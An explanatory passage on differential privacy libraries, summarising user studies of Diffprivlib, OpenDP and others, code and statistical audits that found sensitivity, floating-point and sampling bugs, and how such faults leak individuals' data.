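Afterwards, the participants rated their library on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey scored from 0 to 100. *Usable Differential Privacy* (Murtagh, Taylor and colleagues, 2018) cites two reviews that put the average across all kinds of software between 68 and 70. Participants also said whether they would recommend the library to a colleague. Their answers were used to calculate a net promoter score, which is the percentage of keen recommenders minus the percentage of people unlikely to recommend it.

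| Library | Usability score | Net promoter score | Tasks completed | Correctness of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | 63.89 | 33.33 | All | Totals and averages all wrong |
| Tumult Analytics | 57.64 | −16.67 | Most | All correct |
| PipelineDP | 54.51 | −33.33 | Most | Mostly correct |
| OpenDP | 38.19 | −66.67 | No totals or averages | All correct |

Everyone who used the most popular library broke the privacy guarantee, while the least popular library produced no wrong answers. Ngong and colleagues think participants liked the libraries that let them finish their tasks. This seems right, since participants could tell whether their code ran but not whether its output was private.

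The researchers' records of when participants got stuck support this explanation. Participants got stuck 207 times, only four of them because of a misunderstanding of differential privacy. Most of the problems involved the documentation or the library's functions. Diffprivlib users got stuck 31 times, the fewest of any group, and recovered 27 times, while OpenDP users got stuck 79 times and recovered 22 times. The sensitivity errors did not interrupt anyone, so a developer who judged the libraries by how smoothly the work went would have picked Diffprivlib.

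Tumult Analytics is the exception to the inverse relation. It came second on both satisfaction scores with no wrong answers, perhaps because its interface resembles Spark and Pandas but requires users to wrap the sensitive data in a special object before querying it. This suggests that a strict library can still be pleasant to use, but the evidence is thin. In Ngong and colleagues' conference slides, satisfaction with Tumult Analytics is "high" and satisfaction with PipelineDP is "low", but their usability scores differ by only three points, with six users each. One person changing their mind could move a net promoter score by 17 points. The 26-point usability gap between Diffprivlib and OpenDP is harder to attribute to chance.

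### What the experts knew

All three experts in the Diffprivlib group made the sensitivity error. Some were uneasy about how they had set the sensitivity but could not find the right way. The study's definition of an expert was modest, so this is weak evidence that expertise doesn't help. Participants counted as experts if they answered at least three of four quiz questions correctly, subject to a check in the interview afterwards. The questions covered which of two ε values gives stronger privacy, what two privacy losses add up to, whether taking the absolute value of a private result keeps it private, and what the advantage of differential privacy is, but not sensitivity.

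The Diffprivlib group improved the most on this quiz, from 15 correct answers out of 24 before the tasks to 20 afterwards. Yet every member of the group violated differential privacy twice during the tasks. Evidently, developers can know what ε means without being able to work out how much one restaurant guest can change a total.

Participants also disagreed when the researchers asked how much protection they had provided. One expert thought an ε of about 1 was "maybe" somewhat strong, another thought ε should have been 0.5 or lower, and a novice called the protection very strong.

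### The missing-bounds warning

Song and colleagues studied the case in which Diffprivlib receives the raw data, which it never did in the restaurant trial. They first interviewed five people who work on privacy libraries at Google, IBM, OpenDP and Tumult Labs, and then tested 17 analysts (ten graduate researchers and seven software developers). Nine used Diffprivlib and eight used OpenDP. In a 75-minute session, each participant drew a diagram of how they thought such a library worked, read its documentation and wrote code.

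The first task was to compute the private average of a column of incomes with ε = 1. Participants were told to assume that incomes ranged from 0 to 300,000, so they had the limits they needed. Without limits, OpenDP stops with an error, while Diffprivlib takes them from the data and warns of "additional privacy leakage", as in the opening example. Diffprivlib's documentation for an earlier version describes the same default for a classifier.

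Only three of the nine Diffprivlib users computed the average correctly on their first attempt. The other six did not realise their mistake until a researcher prompted them. All eight OpenDP users were right the first time. If the library had made no difference, the chance of all six wrong answers coming from Diffprivlib users would be about 7 in 1,000. OpenDP users took longer, at 18.4 minutes on average compared with 7.5 for Diffprivlib users, and met more errors, at 7.3 each compared with 1.5.

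Five of the nine Diffprivlib users triggered the missing-bounds warning, and two didn't notice it until a researcher pointed it out. Less experienced users misread it or played it down. One said it was fine for quick development, because the maximum was "probably a pretty decent bound to set". The maximum in the data is a good bound for accuracy, because it is the tightest upper limit that leaves every value intact and so keeps the noise small. Experienced users were puzzled that a privacy library would warn of a leak and still return the answer. One asked why it did not stop with an error, or estimate the limits privately and count this against the privacy budget.

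The warning's wording may be part of the problem, because "additional" suggests a small extra loss on top of the stated ε, when no ε holds.

### How one income gives itself away

The size of the leak can be calculated for a dataset like the one in the study. If 300 people have incomes from 0 to 90,000 with an average of 45,000, ε is 1, and Diffprivlib takes the limits from the data, the noise has a scale of 90,000/300 = 300. The published average will then be within about 900 of the true one 95 per cent of the time, and it will exceed 50,000 only about 3 times in 100 million.

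If someone who earns 3 million replaces one person who earns 45,000, the true average rises by 9,850 to 54,850. The upper limit becomes 3 million, so the scale of the noise rises from 300 to 10,000. The published average then exceeds 50,000 about 69 per cent of the time. One person's income has made this outcome roughly 24 million times as likely, while ε = 1 allows a factor of 2.7.

With fixed limits of 0 and 300,000, the noise has a scale of 1,000 in both cases. The library counts the income of 3 million as 300,000, so the average rises by only 850. The probability of any answer can change by a factor of at most e^(850/1,000), or about 2.3, which is within the guarantee. But the fixed limits more than triple the noise in the ordinary case, and they understate the highest income when there is a millionaire.

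The unclipped income leaks because it both moves the average and widens the noise. Even if someone subtracted its effect on the average, the width of the noise would still reveal that one income was far above the rest.

### Why an error message is not a complete answer

The library developers whom Song and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the default. One defended the warning because it lets newcomers explore the library with little friction, even if that weakens the guarantee somewhat. Another thought that libraries should not compromise privacy for convenience, but also saw a problem with raising an error. Analysts who have to enter limits and don't know any may look up the minimum and maximum in the data themselves and enter those. The error would then disappear, but the result would leak the same information as before.

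The trial could not show how often analysts take the range from the data, because the instructions supplied it. An analyst with a real dataset would have to find a range, and OpenDP cannot detect whether it came from general knowledge or from the data. The perfect score therefore shows that people enter a range when the software requires one and they have been given a good one.

Two of the eight OpenDP users needed significant help from the researchers, and none got past the first task. The most common error came from mixing whole numbers and decimals, which users thought had little to do with privacy. One participant said that outside the study they would already have given up. Some of the researchers among the participants liked another error, which appeared when the user had not stated the size of the dataset, because they knew that the number of people can itself be private.

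### Checking the result

Before they saw any documentation, six of the seven software developers drew the library as a chain in which data go in and a private answer comes out. Only two of these diagrams included a step for choosing a privacy level or limiting the values. Several of the less experienced participants added the limits to their drawings after the tasks, so they learned something about what the library needed from an hour of use.

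The library did not teach participants how to check its output. One OpenDP user ran the code repeatedly to see whether the answers varied enough. This is harmless on invented data, but on real data each run would use up more of the privacy budget.

Song and colleagues also asked participants to repeat the calculation on a version of the data with missing values. As described earlier, the Diffprivlib function for this adds too little noise. None of the nine users noticed until they plotted many results side by side. Only two then read the source code, and one of them found the cause. Some others still trusted the function after seeing the plots. Several participants said that links to research papers made them trust a library more, but nobody clicked on one. This trust can be misplaced even when the user makes no mistakes, since *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found faults in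 several privacy libraries.

### The same difficulty in earlier tools

People had already struggled to set limits on the data in tools that require no programming. Murtagh and colleagues tested PSI, a graphical tool for releasing private statistics, on 20 people with data analysis experience. All of them expressed doubt about how to enter limits and similar details, and nine entered values that would probably have made a result inaccurate. After one person in an earlier pilot copied the limits from the raw data, the researchers added a bold warning beside the input field. None of the 20 copied the limits, although some said they were tempted.

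The paper illustrates the danger with an upper age limit of 115, chosen because the oldest person in the data is 115. Anyone who sees the limit can work out who that person is. In 2018 it could only have been Kane Tanaka of Japan, then the oldest person alive. If the dataset covers people with a particular disease, the limit alone reveals her diagnosis.

The PSI participants did much better at setting ε and δ, mostly because they copied the recommended values. One person swapped the two, setting ε to one millionth and δ to 0.25. Since δ is roughly the probability of a blatant privacy violation, this would have been a serious mistake, and the researchers added a check for it.

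PSI later developed into DP Creator. In *Don't Look at the Data!*, Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023) tested DP Creator on 19 researchers and data archivists. Several did not understand why they had to enter a variable's limits. One asked, "Why am I telling you what you already know?" An analyst who had worked with similar data for a month could not remember whether a variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, guessed too high, and got a useless histogram.

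Another participant entered an unusually wide range for income, believing that more noise would hide it better. A wider range does add noise, but it also increases the amount by which the software allows one person to change the result. These effects cancel out, so the guarantee stays at the same ε and the answer is less accurate. Lowering ε for that statistic would have protected income more strongly.

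### How far the results carry

Both trials were small, and neither assigned people to libraries at random, so Ngong and colleagues did no significance tests. Even six failures out of six is not conclusive, because a group of six would all fail about one time in twenty if 39 per cent of practitioners could do the task correctly. Similarly, eight successes out of eight would happen about one time in twenty if the true success rate were 69 per cent.

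The trials asked a total of 15 people to compute a private average in Diffprivlib. All 15 produced one, but only three were right at the first attempt. Of the 14 people asked to do it in OpenDP, eight produced an average, all correct, though two of those eight needed significant help. The tasks were not identical, and Song and colleagues used a higher-level OpenDP interface meant to be simpler, which may explain some of its users' success. Still, the totals roughly show the trade-off between getting a wrong answer, as most Diffprivlib users did at first, and getting no answer, as six OpenDP users did.

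The studies also covered only participants' first hours with a library, while a developer at work might have weeks, colleagues to ask and a reviewer. More time would probably help OpenDP users most, because they saw error messages when something was wrong. A Diffprivlib user who sets the wrong sensitivity gets a plausible number every time and has little reason to look for a mistake, so practice alone might make them faster without helping them catch the error.

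The second trial may be biased towards OpenDP. Song and colleagues recruited participants through OpenDP's mailing list, three of the four authors were at Harvard, which leads the project, and one author develops one of the libraries. They say they did not aim to promote either library. The first trial, from the University of Vermont, found the same weakness in Diffprivlib, so bias is unlikely to explain that finding. Recruiting from the mailing list also brings in people who already care about differential privacy, so ordinary developers might do worse.

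The libraries have been updated since, but the most important problem apparently remains in Diffprivlib, which still only warns analysts when they leave out the bounds. Its release notes for version 0.6.4 include a fix to how functions that skip missing values calculate bounds, but no change that would turn the warning into an error. The notes for 0.6.5, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of differential-privacy-library*, describe only compatibility fixes. The Diffprivlib package page now lists version 0.6.6. An error would have helped the analysts who left out the bounds, but not the six who did their calculations in Pandas. OpenDP (2025) announced a release of its library that makes common analyses "easier and more idiomatic", so its completion rates might be better today.

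More recent user studies looked at other groups. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (2025) observed 15 people working with Wikipedia statistics that already had privacy protection. Only three of them were familiar with what differential privacy means. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) asked 16 people with experience of real deployments about a public register of such deployments. Neither study tested whether programmers can use a library correctly.

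The 2024 trials also did not test programmers who work with a language model. *DPrivBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about differential privacy, describes an earlier system, DPCheatSheet, in which a model helps non-experts design and write private calculations. A model could remind an analyst to clip the values, or it could write the same faulty call and make it look more trustworthy. Repeating the restaurant tasks with such an assistant would be an easy way to find out.

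## Inspections of privacy library code

A developer can choose sensible limits, pass clean data and set ε correctly, and still lose the guarantee because of a mistake inside the library. A common mistake is underestimating the sensitivity. Suppose the code adds Laplace noise for a sensitivity of 1 at ε = 0.5, but one person can change the result by 10. The noise has a scale of 2, so one person's data can change the probability of an answer by a factor of e^(10/2) = e^5, or about 148, and the actual ε is 5.

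Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) point out in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that if a library underestimates the sensitivity by any factor c, the ε it provides is c times too large. The output doesn't reveal the mistake, so someone has to inspect the code to find it.

### Record and replay

Tudor Cebere, David Erb, Damien Desfontaines and two colleagues built a tool for inspecting privacy library code and used it on 12 open-source libraries. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* describes their method as a grey-box audit because the tool reads intermediate values as a program runs. A black-box audit compares only the final outputs, so it takes a great many runs for a complex program and doesn't locate the fault.

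Desfontaines is the privacy engineer who blogs as Ted, so the audit is not a fully independent second opinion on Diffprivlib. But the paper lists the exact version of each library's code, so anyone can look up the faulty lines.

A differentially private program usually alternates between ordinary steps, such as clipping values or choosing settings, and calls to functions that add noise. Private data may influence the rest of the program only through the noisy results. The tool tests this by running the program twice.

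1. Record. The tool runs the program on a small invented dataset. At every call to a noise function it logs the settings, the declared sensitivity, the value before noise, the noisy result and the state of the random number generator.
2. Replay. It runs the program again on a neighbouring dataset. At every call it logs the new value before noise, but returns the noisy result from the first run and restores the random number generator to its earlier state.
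3. Compare the paths. Both runs now have the same noisy results and the same randomness, so the program should make the same calls in the same order with the same settings. If it doesn't, private data has reached a part of the program that should not depend on it.
4. Compare the values. If the two values before noise differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the declared sensitivity is too low.

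Erb and Fitzsimons, in *Research post*, describe a program that doubles a count and then adds noise for a sensitivity of 1. With three records, the value before noise is 6 and the noisy result is 6.8. With four records, the value before noise is 8, and the tool returns 6.8 again. Because 6 and 8 differ by 2, the program needs twice as much noise.

If the second run drew its own noise, all the later steps would differ too, and nobody could tell whether a difference came from the noise or from a leak. The random number generator matters because libraries also use randomness for other purposes, such as picking batches of training examples in Opacus.

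This procedure assumes that the noise functions are correct. When a library has its own untested noise function, the tool can run that function thousands of times on the two recorded inputs and estimate the privacy loss from the outputs. Testing one function this way takes much less computation than testing the whole program.

### Four faults in detail

The first fault is in SmartNoise, a toolkit that began as a collaboration between Harvard and Microsoft. One of its functions computes a private covariance matrix, which describes how columns of data vary together and is used in methods such as logistic regression. The function makes a clipped copy of the data, `newdata`, and sizes the noise for clipped values, but it computes the covariance from the original, `data`.

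A covariance calculation multiplies pairs of values. If the analyst limits two columns to the range from 0 to 10, one person should add at most 100 to the sum of the products. If the library skips the clipping the analyst asked for, someone with a raw value of 1,000 in both columns adds a million, and noise sized for the limits is 10,000 times too small. The bug does no harm if every possible value lies within the limits, but analysts often set limits below the largest values to reduce the noise, and the people with extreme values then lose their protection.

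Diffprivlib's linear regression has a copying error. To fit a line privately, the function adds noise to several sums, including the sum of each feature's squared values. One person can change that sum by up to the square of the lower or upper limit, whichever is further from zero, so the code should compare the two limits, but it compares the lower limit with itself.

For ages between 20 and 65, the code therefore uses a sensitivity of 20² = 400 instead of the correct 65² = 4,225. According to IBM's *Source code for diffprivlib.models.linear_regression*, the function divides ε equally among the sums. With one feature, one target and no intercept, there are three sums, so each gets a third of a nominal ε of 1. The faulty sum has an actual ε of up to (4,225/400)/3, or about 3.5, which brings the total to about 4.2. If the lower limit is 0, the sensitivity is 0 and the function adds no noise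 to that sum.

The same linear regression model had a similar problem before. IBM's *Releases* page lists a fix in version 0.4.1 for an incorrectly calculated sensitivity.

MOSTLY AI's engine generates synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble the real ones. For a column of numbers, it can run one noisy calculation to estimate the range and another to find the values common enough to keep. Each uses the full ε set aside for the column, but the engine counts that ε only once. When both run, as they can for a column with few distinct values, a nominal ε of 1 is actually 2.

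The fault in Opacus comes from the definition of neighbouring datasets. Its privacy accounting treats two datasets as neighbours if one person's joining or leaving turns one into the other, which makes the number of records private. Yet `make_private`, the function that developers call to set up private training, uses the exact number of records to calculate the expected batch size, and the optimiser then divides each noisy update by that batch size. If neighbours could differ only in the value of one record, both would have the same number of records, and using that number would leak nothing.

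The leak shrinks as the dataset grows. With 20 examples split into two batches, the expected batch size is 10. A 21st example creates a third batch, which lowers the expected size to 7 and makes the noise in each update 43 per cent wider. With a million examples in batches of 1,000, one more example widens the noise by only 0.1 per cent. The audit paper therefore calls this a violation for small datasets. Cebere had reported a similar problem to the Opacus project in 2022, and the problem remained when the paper appeared.

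### The other findings

Several of the remaining faults would be hard to notice in a code review. Synthcity, another library for synthetic data, uses a noise formula that contains the number of features minus a setting called K, so if the two are equal, the noise is zero and the library releases the true value. In Private-PGM, an algorithm called JAM scores its options by subtracting one error from another. One person can shift each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the sensitivity is 4. The original research code used 4, but the library uses a lower figure, apparently because somebody changed it while moving the code.

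Other faults resemble the way Diffprivlib takes missing limits from the data. The dpmm library does the same with the range of each column. Diffprivlib's logistic regression takes its list of possible answers from the training data, so if a model that predicts diagnoses lists a rare disease, it reveals that at least one patient had it. MOSTLY AI's engine uses the raw data to choose which private calculations to run, so an observer who can see that a certain calculation ran learns something that no noise has protected.

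One bug makes SmartNoise SQL overestimate privacy loss. Its odometer adds up the privacy loss over a series of queries. When there are many queries, one of the odometer's formulas should give a lower total than simple addition, but the code leaves out a logarithm. For a δ of one in a million, the formula should contain the logarithm of a million, about 14, but it contains a million instead. This makes the total so high that the odometer always uses a more cautious formula. Users may run out of privacy budget early, but the bug does not expose anyone's data.

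The paper's headline figure is 13 privacy violations across 12 libraries, though all 13 are in eight of the libraries. The count appears to include the harmless SmartNoise SQL bug. The paper's summary table marks only 12 faults, perhaps because it combines two similar ones in MOSTLY AI. The true number of faults is probably higher than 13, because the researchers stopped testing an implementation once they found a bug in it.

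They also fed infinite values and NaN ("not a number") to ten algorithms from six libraries, and seven failed on both. Clipping usually checks whether a value is above the upper limit or below the lower one. Both checks are false for NaN, so it passes through unclipped and can turn the final result into NaN. In real data, a NaN can mean that a patient has not been tested yet, so anyone who sees a NaN result then knows that the dataset contains such a patient.

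Crashes can leak information in the same way. Desfontaines reports on the Ted blog that Diffprivlib's median function always returned an answer for a list of one 0 and 2,982 ones, and always crashed when the list had one more 1. A product that ran every day could work for months before one new record made it crash.

The researchers gave the maintainers 60 days to fix the bugs before publishing the details. The published version does not yet include the promised account of how the maintainers dealt with the bugs, and the only status it gives is that Opacus remains unpatched. Erb and Fitzsimons add that several of the projects have agreed to run the tool's checks automatically, which is encouraging but doesn't show that any particular bug has been fixed.

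### Why a clean result is not a proof

The audit found no violations in OpenDP, JAX Privacy, PipelineDP or Google's differential privacy library, but it covered only parts of some of them. The researchers tested two synthetic data algorithms in the Python version of OpenDP, although most of the library is written in Rust. They tested one clustering algorithm from Google's library. They left out Tumult Analytics because it runs across many machines and the tool can't control the randomness on all of them.

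Even for the code it covers, the tool can only find faults that show up on the datasets someone tries. It will miss a fault triggered by an unusual value or a rarely used option if no test includes one. If a function fails at random in one run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs will miss the failure about nine times in ten. A developer also has to mark by hand which values should stay the same between the two runs, so an unmarked value can leak without the tool reporting it.

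The audit found no issue in diffprivlib's histogram function, but Ted had already described one. The function accepts weights that make some records count more than others, but doesn't adjust the noise to match. A record with a weight of 10 changes its bar by 10, while the noise is sized for a change of 1. This is the mistake described at the start of this section. Presumably the audit's tests did not use weights.

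All of this evidence comes from libraries that publish their code. A company that keeps its privacy code secret may have made more or fewer mistakes, but outsiders can't inspect the code to find out.

### Noise on a real computer

A careful programmer could have avoided the faults described so far by following the mathematics exactly. Other faults arise because computers have to round. They store decimals as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, and the gaps between these numbers grow with their size. In the usual 64-bit format, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 2^−52 apart, and those between 2 and 4 are twice as far apart.

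In 2012 the computer scientist Ilya Mironov showed that these gaps can destroy the guarantee. Desfontaines gives a simplified example in *Tiny bits matter*. Rounding makes some answers impossible when the computer adds noise to a true value of 3, and different answers impossible when it adds noise to 4. If 3.75 can come from 3 but not from 4, an observer who sees 3.75 can rule out 4 with certainty, which no value of ε allows.

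Mironov also proposed a fix, the snapping mechanism, which rounds the noisy answer to a coarser grid and limits its range. He proved that this restores differential privacy with a slightly larger ε. The mechanism makes answers somewhat less accurate and works only for Laplace noise, so several libraries adopted other fixes.

Those remedies were incomplete. Desfontaines broke the one in Diffprivlib within three months. Desfontaines also found the same weakness in OpenDP and in SmartNoise Core, an older SmartNoise component. Both used high-precision arithmetic to generate noise without gaps, but adding the noise to the true value brought the gaps back. In the 64-bit format, adding any noise to 1 gives a multiple of 2^−53, while adding the same noise to 0 may give a finer number. So if an answer isn't a multiple of 2^−53, the true value was not 1.

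OpenDP and SmartNoise Core users had to switch on a special option to use floating-point features, and the documentation described the option as possibly dangerous. Diffprivlib's users had no such warning. According to IBM's release notes for version 0.5.0, the library samples noise securely to prevent floating-point leaks.

### Sums that change too much

Casacuberta and colleagues found a more basic problem, which occurs before the program adds any noise. Nearly every privacy library has a function that clips values to a range and adds them up. The function's sensitivity is the most that one person can change the sum. In theory, this is the largest absolute value in the range if people can join or leave, or the upper limit minus the lower one if a record can only change its value. They found that every library they studied, including Diffprivlib, Opacus, SmartNoise and Google's, used these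 formulas, but that in every one the sum could change by more.

One cause is overflow. An eight-bit whole number can hold values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 brings it back to 0. A person whose record should change the sum by 1 then changes it by 255. Larger formats overflow at higher values, but the resulting change is bigger. With 64-bit numbers, about 131,000 records and a very high upper limit, the sum can change by over 65,000 times the expected amount.

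Overflow is harmless if the noise wraps around in the same way, because 255 and 0 are then next to each other, like 12 and 1 on a clock. Several libraries already wrapped the noise by default. Diffprivlib did not, because it added up whole numbers but used floating-point noise.

Rounding is a second cause. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits might sum eleven people's values, each between 104 and 106. The sensitivity should be 2. If the first ten values are all 104, their total is 1,040. An eleventh value of 104 gives 1,144, which the computer rounds to 1,140, while 106 gives 1,146, which it rounds to 1,150. The sum changes by 10 instead of 2, so a nominal ε of 0.5 is really at least 2.5. Real computers keep more digits, but the same thing happens when the values are large and the range is narrow.

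Small rounding errors can also accumulate. In one example in *Widespread Underestimation*, removing one person's data changes a sum of about a billion 64-bit numbers by 33 times the expected amount. Formats with fewer digits, which are common in machine learning, produce a discrepancy this large with far fewer records.

The order of the data can also change the sum. In the 32-bit floating-point format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. If the running total is 16,777,216 and the computer adds 1, the result rounds back down, so adding a million ones, one at a time, leaves the total unchanged. If the million ones come first, the final total is a million higher. Differential privacy theory usually treats a dataset as an unordered collection, so both orders should give the same sum.

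Casacuberta and colleagues tested the consequences by running the libraries' private sums on pairs of neighbouring datasets and guessing which dataset produced each answer. In one experiment they guessed wrong in 3 of 20,000 runs. At a true ε of 0.5, even the best guesser would be wrong about 7,500 times if the two datasets came up equally often.

The researchers built these datasets for their attacks and acknowledge that such data are unlikely to occur naturally. The risk is greatest in systems that let outsiders write their own queries, because a query can transform ordinary data into a dataset of this kind. A statistics office that publishes a fixed set of tables faces less risk. Stating the nominal ε as proven would still be wrong, and other attacks may exist that need no special queries.

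Mironov's 2012 paper had described part of this ten years earlier. It gave an example where two sums that should differ by 1 differed by 129, and suggested Kahan summation, a more accurate way of adding. According to Casacuberta and colleagues, hardly anyone noticed that part of the paper. They also show that Kahan summation doesn't prevent the single-rounding problem, because the error arises when the computer stores the final total. All four authors belong to the OpenDP project and found the flaws, including OpenDP's own, while trying to write proofs for its code.

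### Repairs to the arithmetic

Casacuberta and colleagues told the affected projects about the flaws 30 days before publication, and all of them indicated they were working on repairs. Some of the repairs are simple. If the number of records is public, a library can check in advance that the sum can't overflow. A library can also convert decimals to whole numbers and add the noise before converting back, or keep floating-point sums and declare a larger sensitivity that allows for rounding. For ordinary 64-bit sums of fewer than 67 million records, 1.5 times the theoretical sensitivity is enough under the conditions in the paper.

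OpenDP began to change its code along these lines in 2022. It has also kept its restriction on floating-point features. In a May 2026 copy of its documentation, a linear regression example has to enable these features before it runs.

Diffprivlib's record is weaker. Version 0.5.2 added Mironov's snapping mechanism as an extra, but Ted found the vulnerable code still in place more than three years after reporting the flaw in the library's other noise functions. By then, another tool's developers had copied the method. Diffprivlib's maintainers replied that they had published new research on the problem in 2024 and expected to build it into the library "in due course". The library's package page lists that research among its references.

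## Statistical audits of trained models and data generators

A researcher can also test a privacy guarantee without reading any code, by attacking the program's output. In this kind of privacy audit, the auditor runs the program many times on two neighbouring datasets, guesses which dataset produced each output, and counts the correct guesses. If the guesses are correct more often than the stated ε allows, the guarantee is false, whatever the cause. The grey-box audit in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* needed a program's intermediate values, but an auditor can test a trained neural network or a generator of artificial records using only its output.

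### From a successful attack to a bound on ε

Suppose D is a set of training data and D′ is the same set with one extra example. The auditor trains many models on each. If a model's error on the extra example falls below a chosen threshold, the auditor guesses that the model was trained on D′. The true positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of models trained on D′ for which the auditor makes this guess, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the same fraction for models trained on D.

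The models that trigger the guess form a set of possible outputs, so the definition of differential privacy applies to them: TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the actual ε. A proof gives an upper bound, so if the auditor's lower bound exceeds it, either the proof or the program is wrong.

An auditor who by chance gets one true positive and no false positives would calculate an infinite ε. To guard against such flukes, careful auditors use the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are plausible given the counts, usually taken from Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals. This limits how large an ε a small audit can show. An attacker who guesses correctly on all of 400 models of each kind can show only that ε is at least 4.7, at 95 per cent confidence.

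### Noise 4,096 times too small

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited backpropagation clipping, a variant of DP-SGD whose inventors had published their code. The inventors reported 98.9 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 0.00001, which beat the state of the art by a factor of 30.

The auditors' extra example was a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They tried 25 digits to find the one that was easiest to detect, and trained another 2,000 models to choose the threshold. They then discarded all of these models so that picking the best attack could not bias the result, and trained 100,000 new models on each dataset.

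The attack flagged 4,922 of the models that had seen the example and 174 of those that had not. Using intervals so wide that the chance of error was below one in ten billion, the auditors put the TPR at 4.491 per cent or more and the FPR at 0.274 per cent or less. The formula gives

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) = ln(16.39) ≈ 2.796

so ε is above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value. With the same FPR, an ε of 0.21 would have allowed at most about 340 true positives. The auditors trained so many models partly to get a better-looking graph. About 1,000 models, or eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99 per cent confidence.

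The cause was a wrong sensitivity. In each training step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the change to the model that would reduce its error on that example. It clips each gradient to a maximum size, adds the gradients up, and adds noise in proportion to the maximum. The audited code averaged the errors over the batch first, which shrank each example's signal by the batch size. Because the clipping came afterward, one example could still contribute up to the full maximum. The programmers assumed that the averaging came after the clipping and divided the sensitivity by the batch size. With batches of 4,096, the noise was 4,096 times smaller than the proof required. The actual ε could therefore be far above 2.79, since an audit only finds the leakage its attack can detect.

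These programmers were differential privacy researchers working on their own method. They included Joseph Near, who had co-written the comparison of five privacy libraries, and Ivoline Ngong, who later led the restaurant trial. They accepted the finding and increased the noise to the correct amount, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a quick test that checks whether a batch's total gradient is larger than the batch size times the sensitivity, which should be impossible. This test would have caught the researchers' mistake.

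### Six versions of PATE-GAN

PATE-GAN is a popular method for generating synthetic data with differential privacy. It divides the real records among several "teacher" models, which vote on whether a record is real or generated. The program adds noise to the vote, and a "student" model learns from the noisy results. The generator then learns to fool the student and never uses the real data directly. Because each record reaches only one teacher, one person can change only one teacher's vote, so a small amount of noise is supposed to be enough to protect privacy.

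*The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) tested six public versions of PATE-GAN. Some of the method's original authors wrote three of them, and the others came from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and SmartNoise. The auditors set ε to 1 and looked only at the synthetic data. All six versions leaked more than that setting allows, both on a tiny dataset designed to expose leaks and on a real medical table, where the target was one of the table's own records. The medical result is more worrying because the auditors found the leak without inventing unusual data.

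The researchers then read the code and counted 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. Two versions, including the code released with the original paper, had no teachers, and a single model was trained on every record. In Synthcity's version, every teacher was eventually trained on all the data. In the original authors' 2021 update, an indexing mistake gave all the teachers the same part of the data. One programmer used `^` to raise a number to a power, but in Python this symbol performs a different operation on the binary digits. Four versions took the range of each column directly from the data, as Diffprivlib does by default.

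Two of the 19 faults make the program overstate its privacy loss, which errs on the safe side. The researchers found only one of these two, and no other faults, in SmartNoise's version, yet it still failed the audit. Ganev and colleagues suggest the reason may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and that of PATE, the older method it builds on. If so, the theorem itself is at fault, and a programmer could follow the published method exactly and still leak data.

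None of the six versions matched the accuracy in the original paper. The original code came close only when the researchers let it copy the number of records with each label from the training data without adding noise. This reduced the average shortfall from 25 per cent to 3 per cent, so the published accuracy seems to have depended on this leak. Backpropagation clipping also reached its record accuracy because noise was missing. A developer who picks a private method by its benchmark scores may therefore be more likely to pick a broken one.

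Synthcity and SmartNoise each have more than 4,500 downloads a month. The researchers reported the faults to all the maintainers in June 2024, with the lines of code and possible fixes, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them.

### Random batches in the proof, shuffled batches in practice

A more widespread problem with DP-SGD is that most training software picks batches differently from the way the usual proof assumes. The proof assumes Poisson sampling, in which every example joins every batch independently with the same small probability. An outsider then can't tell which steps used a given person's data, and this uncertainty makes the proved ε much smaller. Most software instead shuffles the examples and cuts the list into batches of equal size, so each example appears exactly once in every pass over the data (an epoch).

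The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD acknowledged that it shuffled the data in practice for efficiency but assumed independent draws to make the analysis easier. Many developers have since also trained with shuffled batches and reported the ε for Poisson sampling. Shuffling is convenient because graphics processors work best with batches of equal size, and because fetching random examples is slow when a dataset doesn't fit in memory. Opacus supports Poisson sampling. TensorFlow Privacy, Google's library for private training, has a function that calculates ε for Poisson sampling and includes a reminder of that assumption. Shuffling is still used in practice. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) concentrates on shuffling for this reason, and *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) calls Poisson sampling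 "practically uncommon".

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares Poisson sampling with shuffling over one epoch of 10,000 batches. The comparison sets δ to one in a million and the noise's standard deviation to half of one example's maximum contribution. With Poisson sampling, ε is below 1.96. With shuffling, it is above 10.99, so the probability of an output can change by a factor of nearly 60,000 instead of about 7. Without any shuffling, ε would be 10.997, so shuffling adds almost no privacy at this noise level.

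Their argument uses an extreme dataset. Every example contributes −1 to its batch's total, except for one target, which contributes +1. In the neighbouring dataset, a blank that contributes 0 replaces the target. With 100 examples in a batch, every total before noise is −100 except one, which is −98 with the target and −99 with the blank. Because the batches are all the same size, this batch stands out in both cases, and the attacker only has to judge whether it differs from the others by 2 or by 1.

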